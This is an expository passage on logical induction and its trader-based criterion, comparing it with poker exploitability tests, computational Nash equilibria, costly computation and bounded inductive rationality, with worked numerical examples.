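Here $b(p)$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 40 to 35 cents, and $s(p)$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the price rises from 50 to 55 cents. At 38 cents, for example, the trader buys 40% of the amount it still has room for. Its holding stays between 0 and 1 share, it never pays more than 40 cents a share, and it never sells for less than 50.

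The general proof has the same form. If a price never settles, it drops below some fixed level and rises above some higher fixed level infinitely often. Some polynomial-time trader has those two levels written into its program and exploits the prices. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence must therefore approach a limit, whether or not the axioms can decide the sentence.

Other traders force these limits to obey the laws of probability. If the limit price of a theorem were 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share each day, gaining about 10 cents on each.

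The limit price of a sentence that the axioms cannot refute must also be above zero. If it were zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 or less, another at 12.5 or less, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar in total, but there would always be an allowed assignment under which all of its shares paid out. This counts as exploitation even if the axioms cannot prove the sentence either and nobody ever has to pay the trader, because the criterion protects the reasoner from unlimited possible losses as well as actual ones.

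### Building a logical inductor

The construction first needs a list of all polynomial-time traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, they run the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it trades nothing. The list then contains every polynomial-time trader and nothing else.

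The next step limits each trader's losses to a budget of $b$ dollars. Before each trade, the algorithm checks every assignment that the published theorems allow. Let $V_W$ be the trader's net worth under assignment $W$ before the trade, and let $L_W$ be what the trade would lose under $W$. The algorithm multiplies the trade by

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1,\ L_W/(b+V_W)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose a trader with a budget of 5 dollars has already lost 3 under some assignment and proposes a trade that could lose 8 more. It has 2 dollars left, so the algorithm shrinks the trade to a quarter of its size. A trader that has used up its budget under some allowed assignment must stop trading.

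The right budget for a trader is not known in advance, so the algorithm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It adds all their orders together, giving trader number $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, which keeps the number of active traders finite. The most that all of them can lose together is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

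If any single trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars on the others.

The algorithm must now find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. It has the trader's formula, so it can work out the trader's order at any prices before setting them. One rule for adjusting prices adds the number of shares ordered to each price, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the combined trader either does not trade, buys at a full dollar or sells for nothing, and none of these can make a profit.

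Suppose there is one sentence, and the trader orders $2(0.7-p)$ shares at price $p$. The fixed point is 70 cents, where the order is zero. If the trader orders $2(1.2-p)$ shares instead, it buys at every price, and the fixed point is one dollar. At that price the trader buys 0.4 shares and pays one dollar per share, which is the most a share could be worth.

Applying the rule repeatedly may not find the fixed point. In the first example, the rule takes a price of 50 cents to 90, and 90 back to 50. The exact fixed point may also be irrational. The algorithm therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ under any assignment. Over all days, these gains add up to less than a dollar. The combined trader therefore does not exploit the prices, so no polynomial-time trader does.

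The published theorems affect these prices only through the budgets. When a proof of $\phi$ appears, it rules out the assignments in which $\phi$ is false, so buying $\phi$ no longer puts any of a trader's budget at risk. Traders who want to buy it can place larger orders, which push up the price. Traders who have bet heavily against $\phi$ may run out of money.

### What the bound on traders buys

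Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a theory of mathematical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. They generally proved a property by describing a trader who would profit if the prices lacked it.

A logical inductor's prices can reflect a pattern long before deduction confirms it. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program on input $n$ proves it for that input, but the run may take far longer than $n$ days. The sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down. A trader can buy one share of the day's sentence when its price is below 95 cents, wait for the proof and then start again. If the price on the day were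 below 95 cents infinitely often, this trader would make unlimited profit, at least 5 cents per share, while never risking more than one share at a time. The same argument works for any threshold below a dollar, so the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ must approach one dollar, even if the proof comes much later.

Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related before they learn which ones are true. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each input, so that exactly one of the sentences "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. If the prices of the three sentences kept adding up to only 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and wait until the three shares together were certain to be worth a dollar. The prices must therefore converge to a total of one dollar, even when the output is too hard to predict.

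### Sequences that look random

Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that a polynomial-time trader can use. One example is the sequence "The digit of π at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7" for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that nobody could write out even $\text{Ack}(4,4)$ in decimal. About one in ten of these digits should be a 7, but no one knows a fast way to predict which ones.

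To define this kind of randomness, let $\theta_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. A trader's method for picking sentences gives each one a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency $q$ if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = q$$

for every set of weights that a polynomial-time program can produce as formulas in the market prices. In other words, no such method picks out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest. For these sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of sentence $n$ on day $n$ approaches $q$, or 10 cents in the π example.

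If the prices kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could buy at those times. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would gain an average of 3 cents per share. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one undecided share at a time. It may not have time to check which earlier sentences the deductive process has settled, so it counts each one as undecided until a short computation shows otherwise. Its profits therefore grow more slowly, but still without limit.

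A slower method might perfectly predict a sequence that looks random to polynomial-time traders. For example, suppose the sentence for day $n$ is "the digit of π at position $2^n$ is odd". The known ways to find the digit at position $N$ take at least about $N$ steps, so the work roughly doubles every day and grows faster than any polynomial. If the sequence is pseudorandom, the price of each day's sentence on that day approaches 50 cents. A trader with exponential time could compute the digit each day and gain about 50 cents a day forever. The criterion allows this because it only covers polynomial-time traders. The deductive process eventually settles each sentence and its price moves to 0 or 1 dollar, but the slower trader has already traded at about 50 cents by then.

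Prices can also be reasonable even when the reasoner's record looks terrible. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit per block determines whether its sentences are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for every sentence. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next block is false, at least 90% of the first 11,111 are false. Buying a share in each sentence of the block of 1,000 would risk 500 dollars on a single guess, and the next block would risk 5,000. Garrabrant and colleagues extended their theorem to such sequences by considering only methods that limit the amount bet before earlier answers are known.

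### Why polynomial time

Polynomial time is a convenient limit for traders, partly because a combination of polynomial-time programs generally also runs in polynomial time. It is not crucial to the definition, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory. The same construction works for traders limited to linear time, although the resulting prices would lack some of the properties above.

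A logical inductor also contains a sequence of prices that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. A post on the Alignment Forum, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, proves this by looking at the prices only on days $2^{2^n}$. The fifth of these days is day 4,294,967,296, and the sixth is about day $1.8\times10^{19}$. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the prices on these days. A polynomial-time trader could then copy its trades on these days and do nothing on all others, because the day numbers grow so quickly that a polynomial in the day number allows enough time for the exponential computation. The polynomial-time trader would therefore exploit the full sequence, which is impossible.

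The limit on traders therefore determines when the prices must reflect a pattern. They must also reflect a pattern that takes exponential time to compute, but perhaps only on days that are extremely far apart.

### No useful deadline

The criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day, because a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The prices could also be nonsense for the first trillion days.

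The construction limits how much each trader can gain, but the limit is too large to be useful. The combined trader gains less than 1 dollar and loses at most 2 dollars on the other traders, so trader number $k$ with budget $b$ must gain less than $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. Suppose the trader who buys at 30 cents and sells at 60 is number 100 on the list, with a budget of one dollar. Its gain could then reach about $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars, so the price could swing about $2.5\times10^{31}$ times before it had to settle. The bound also does not limit how many days pass between swings.

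A better algorithm could not provide a general deadline. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below one dollar, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Anyone could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence $\phi$ is provable by running two searches at once. The first is for a proof of $\phi$, and it succeeds if $\phi$ is provable. The second is for a level and a day past the calculated deadline on which the price of $\phi$ is at or below that level. It succeeds if $\phi$ is not provable, because the limit price of $\phi$ is then below one dollar. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

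### Slower than the traders it resists

The algorithm's running time depends on how it lists traders and fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify, but it is enormous in any case. To check one list of prices for 100 unrelated sentences, a direct search has to consider $2^{100}$ (about $1.3\times10^{30}$) truth assignments. Even if the algorithm tried only prices in whole cents, there would be about $2.7\times10^{200}$ lists to check. The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on a conjecture that someone wants to settle.

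A cleverer search might be much faster, but no logical inductor for arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If one did, a polynomial-time trader could bet on a new sentence each day that says "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". The trader would compute the price in advance, then buy one share if it is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents each time. The continuity rule would allow this, because the trader would submit each order as a constant, not as a function of the price. By waiting for the deductive process to settle one sentence before betting on another, the trader would limit its risk and so exploit the prices. A logical inductor is safe from this trader only because its prices take too long for the trader to compute.

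Garrabrant and colleagues present logical induction as a theoretical ideal, not a practical tool. They suggest that a practical version might use a small collection of fast traders, a limited subject and approximately stable prices, but leave open how well it would perform. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, training them with bounded classes of traders that include an adversary that learns. Restricting the traders makes safe prices easier to find, but the prices can then miss any pattern that those traders cannot detect.

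## Poker exploiters and polynomial-time traders compared

Exploitability tests in poker and the logical induction criterion have the same basic form, though they differ in most details. In both, a defender (a bot in poker, a sequence of prices in logical induction) passes if no attacker from a limited class makes more than a permitted profit.

| | LBR and ABR | Lifetime standard | Logical induction |
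|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | A short lookahead or a training budget | 61 million hands | Polynomial running time |
| Profit that counts | Average winnings per hand | A total too large to be luck | Net worth with a floor and no ceiling |
| What the attacker can look up | Every probability in the bot's strategy | Every probability in the bot's strategy | All prices up to today's |
| Who moves last | The attacker | The attacker | The defender |
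| Who has more computing power | Varies | The attacker | The defender |
| Period | A sample of hands | 70 years | Forever |
| Evidence | Measurement | Exact calculation | Proof |

Computing power varies in the first column because LBR can need far more computation per hand than the bot it plays, but computing the bot's strategy beforehand can take a supercomputer.

### A small loss forever or a large loss once

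Neither the lifetime standard nor the logical induction criterion implies the other. Cepheus meets the lifetime standard but would fail a poker version of the criterion. That version would have to use expected winnings, because actual winnings depend on luck. As Bowling and colleagues point out, even a perfect opponent is not guaranteed to be ahead after any finite number of hands, so the opponent's possible losses have no limit.

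His expected losses do have a limit. If he alternates seats with Cepheus and starts as the non-dealer, he expects to lose about 0.088 big blinds on the first hand. His expected total loss never exceeds that, because he gains about 0.002 big blinds over every two hands. After a billion hands he expects to be 986,000 big blinds ahead, and his expected winnings keep growing without bound. He therefore exploits Cepheus in the sense that Garrabrant and colleagues define, with expected winnings in place of net worth.

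Restricting an opponent to polynomial time would not make Cepheus less exploitable. Limit hold'em is a finite game, so a best response is a finite table, and looking up an action takes no longer on the billionth hand than on the first. The same is true of no-limit hold'em, although its table is too large to write down. A limit on how fast running time grows matters only if the problems also keep growing, as they can in logical induction.

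To pass, a defender's expected losses would have to add up to a finite total, however long play continued. An exact equilibrium strategy would pass, and so would a bot that improved quickly enough. Suppose a program continued Cepheus's training by one round of CFR+ after every hand, and its exploitability after $T$ rounds kept falling in proportion to $T^{-1.48}$, the trend that Burch found. Starting from the 1,579 rounds behind Cepheus, its total expected loss would be about

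$$0.986\cdot\frac{1579}{0.48} \approx 3{,}240 \text{ thousandths of a big blind},$$

or 3.2 big blinds for the whole of eternity. (It would be a slow game, since each round took about an hour on 200 machines.) If exploitability fell only in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, the total would have no limit.

A logical inductor can fail in the opposite way. If we change any logical inductor's price for "1 + 1 = 2" to 50 cents on each of the 25,550 days in seventy years, it is still a logical inductor, because the change affects only finitely many days. But a trader who buys one share a day gains $12,775 over that time, and because the gain involves no luck, any statistical test would detect the loss.

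### Who can see whose plan

LBR, ABR and the perfect opponent in the lifetime argument all attack a finished strategy that does not adapt to them. In the construction by Garrabrant and colleagues, the defender moves last, setting each day's prices after reading the traders' formulas.

The criterion applies to a finished sequence of prices, so this advantage is less unfair than it looks. No polynomial-time trader may exploit those prices, even one written by someone who has studied the algorithm that produces them. The algorithm does not need advance information about such a trader, because its list already contains every polynomial-time trader.

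Poker bots and logical inductors resist exploitation for different reasons. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows her strategy and has unlimited computing power, because he cannot predict her next choice. The prices that Garrabrant and colleagues construct involve no randomness, so anyone with enough time could work out tomorrow's prices today. They are safe from exploitation only because the traders lack that time.

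The complete list of traders also allows one proof to cover all of them. Lisý and Bowling, by contrast, tried at most six settings of LBR against each competition bot in their main tests. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of exactly 100 bits alone, too many to run one by one.

But the tests give definite losses for bots that exist, whereas the proof concerns an algorithm too slow to run.

### Replacing randomness with computation

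Cryptographers and game theorists have studied a middle case, in which the attacker and defender are both limited to polynomial time. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point if the choices match while the other wins a point if they differ. A player can guarantee breaking even on average by flipping a fair coin every round, which takes $n$ random bits for $n$ rounds.

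*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) proves that polynomial-time players can manage with far fewer random bits if *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. For any positive $\delta$ and $k$, and for large enough $n$, there is a pair of strategies that each use at most $n^\delta$ random bits, and neither player can gain more than $n^{-k}$ by deviating from them. Each player uses a pseudorandom generator to expand a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time program can reliably tell from real coin flips.

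Suppose a player generates her moves for a million rounds from a 128-bit seed. An opponent with unlimited computing power can try all $2^{128}$ seeds and discard those that don't fit her play so far. After 148 rounds, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a million. He can then predict the other 999,852 rounds and win them all. But at a billion seeds a second, his search would take about $10^{22}$ years. Her full exploitability is therefore close to the maximum of one point per round, while her exploitability relative to realistic opponents is close to zero.

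This kind of safety depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that if they do not, any efficient player who uses fewer random bits than there are rounds loses a noticeable amount to some polynomial-time opponent.

The same issue arises in poker. Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g is calculated from the probabilities in its strategy, on the assumption that its choices are truly random. If a program made those choices with a pseudorandom generator, an opponent who could work out the seed might win far more. The figure would still be a good estimate of what any other opponent could win.

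### A cryptographic protocol for Chicken

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) defines this middle case in general terms. A *computational Nash equilibrium* is a pair of efficient strategies from which no polynomial-time player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. A gain is negligible if, as the encryption keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length.

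The example is the game of Chicken, which is not zero-sum, so cooperation can benefit both players. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the row player's payoff.

| | Chicken out | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Chicken out** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players choose independently, the only equilibrium that treats them equally is for each to dare half the time, which gives both an average of 2.5. A trusted mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes other than mutual daring, with equal probability, and telling each player only their own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will chicken out, and gets 5. A player told to chicken out knows that the other is equally likely to dare or chicken out, so obeying and daring both earn 2.5 on average. Neither has a reason to disobey, and each gets 10/3 on average.

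Two players with unlimited computing power cannot replace the mediator by talking beforehand. Imre Bárány showed that talking lets them reach only mixtures of the ordinary equilibria, which here give each player at most 3 if they share equally. Dodis and colleagues proved that polynomial-time players can get the full 10/3 each if secure two-party protocols exist.

In their protocol, one player, the Preparer, encrypts both moves in each of the three outcomes, shuffles the outcomes and sends the list to the other player, the Chooser. The Chooser picks an entry at random, re-encrypts the Preparer's move so that the Preparer cannot tell which entry it came from, and sends it back. The Preparer decrypts it and learns what to play. Finally, the Preparer reveals the Chooser's moves in their shuffled order, and the Chooser reads the one from the chosen entry.

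Both players must also prove, without revealing their secrets, that they followed the steps. If one is caught cheating, the other dares, so the cheater gets a payoff of at most 1.

The Chooser still has an encrypted copy of the Preparer's move. A Chooser with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and dare whenever both players were supposed to chicken out, earning 5 instead of 4. That happens one time in three, so the Chooser's average would rise from 10/3 to 11/3, and the Preparer's would fall to 7/3, less than the 2.5 available without any protocol. With the same protocol and encrypted message, a polynomial-time Chooser can gain only a negligible amount.

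Logical induction needs no assumption about encryption, because the inductor can use much more computing power than the traders. Dodis and colleagues limit both players' computing power in the same way, so each must rely on puzzles that are easy to set and hard to solve.

### Charging for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass count computation against a player's payoff. The earlier *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) gives the example of a player who has to say whether a large number is prime. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, however long that takes. If computation lowers the payoff, guessing may be better.

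A game can also have no equilibrium when computation lowers a player's payoff. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, randomising slightly lowers a player's payoff and making a fixed throw does not. A random mixture never earns more than the best throw in it, so each player would do better with a fixed throw. But if both make fixed throws, at least one of them can gain by switching to a different throw. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) notes that an equilibrium always exists if randomising does not lower payoffs and a program can calculate all the relevant probabilities.

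In poker, an exploiter's profit depends on whether it pays for computation once or on every hand. If computing a best response to Cepheus cost the equivalent of 1,000 big blinds, the exploiter would recover that cost after about a million hands, and its expected profit would then grow without limit. If playing the best response cost more than the 0.986 mbb per hand it wins on average, it would never be worth using.

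### From beliefs to decisions

Logical induction concerns beliefs, but a poker player also has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adapts the approach to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In round $t$, the agent picks an option, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its attackers are *hypotheses*, efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward $h_t$.

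The agent has to meet two requirements. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must follow its advice often enough to show that the promises are false. More precisely, if a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, its record on the set $M$ of test rounds,

$$\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t),$$

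must fall without limit over the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises $x_t$ is always accurate, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. If the digits are unpredictable, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises any fixed amount below one half, such as 0.49, earns more than it promises on average, so the estimate must eventually be at least that amount too. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn these amounts, which means learning to take the digit when $x_t$ is below one half and the known amount when it is above.

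Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis $i$ gets $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$.

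With this allowance, the agent overestimates by less than 0.00003 per round on average over the first million rounds, because total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. But a hypothesis that gives good advice may go untested for a very long time. If other hypotheses always bid 0.5, hypothesis number 100 cannot match their bids until about round $10^{2171}$. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$ would reduce this to about six million rounds, but raise the limit on average overestimation over the first million rounds to about 0.003.

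Like a logical inductor, the agent needs more computing power than its attackers. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never show that the promise was false. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's running time need only grow slightly faster than that of the hypotheses.

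They also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some amount in each round, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. This gives the agent a form of protection against exploitation, since nobody can keep extracting money from it if it can walk away.

This standard differs from regret, which CFR minimises in poker. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, while a second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always picks the first option does as well as possible, but it has a regret of 1/2 per round because the second option would have paid 1. If it alternated between the two, its regret would fall to 1/4 per round, but so would its reward. An independent source of randomness would solve this problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that rationality should require an agent to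 randomise.

The resulting guarantee is weak for games like poker, because when two such agents play each other, each is guaranteed only what the best *fixed* action would secure. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, every fixed throw can lose, so the guarantee is 0. Random throws would guarantee an average of 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents meeting their criterion can settle into almost any pattern that gives each of them more than the guarantee, including one in which the same agent wins about 99 rounds in 100. The loser tests other throws, but its opponent may play differently in exactly those rounds, so the loser never finds a better strategy. For the same reason, two agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.
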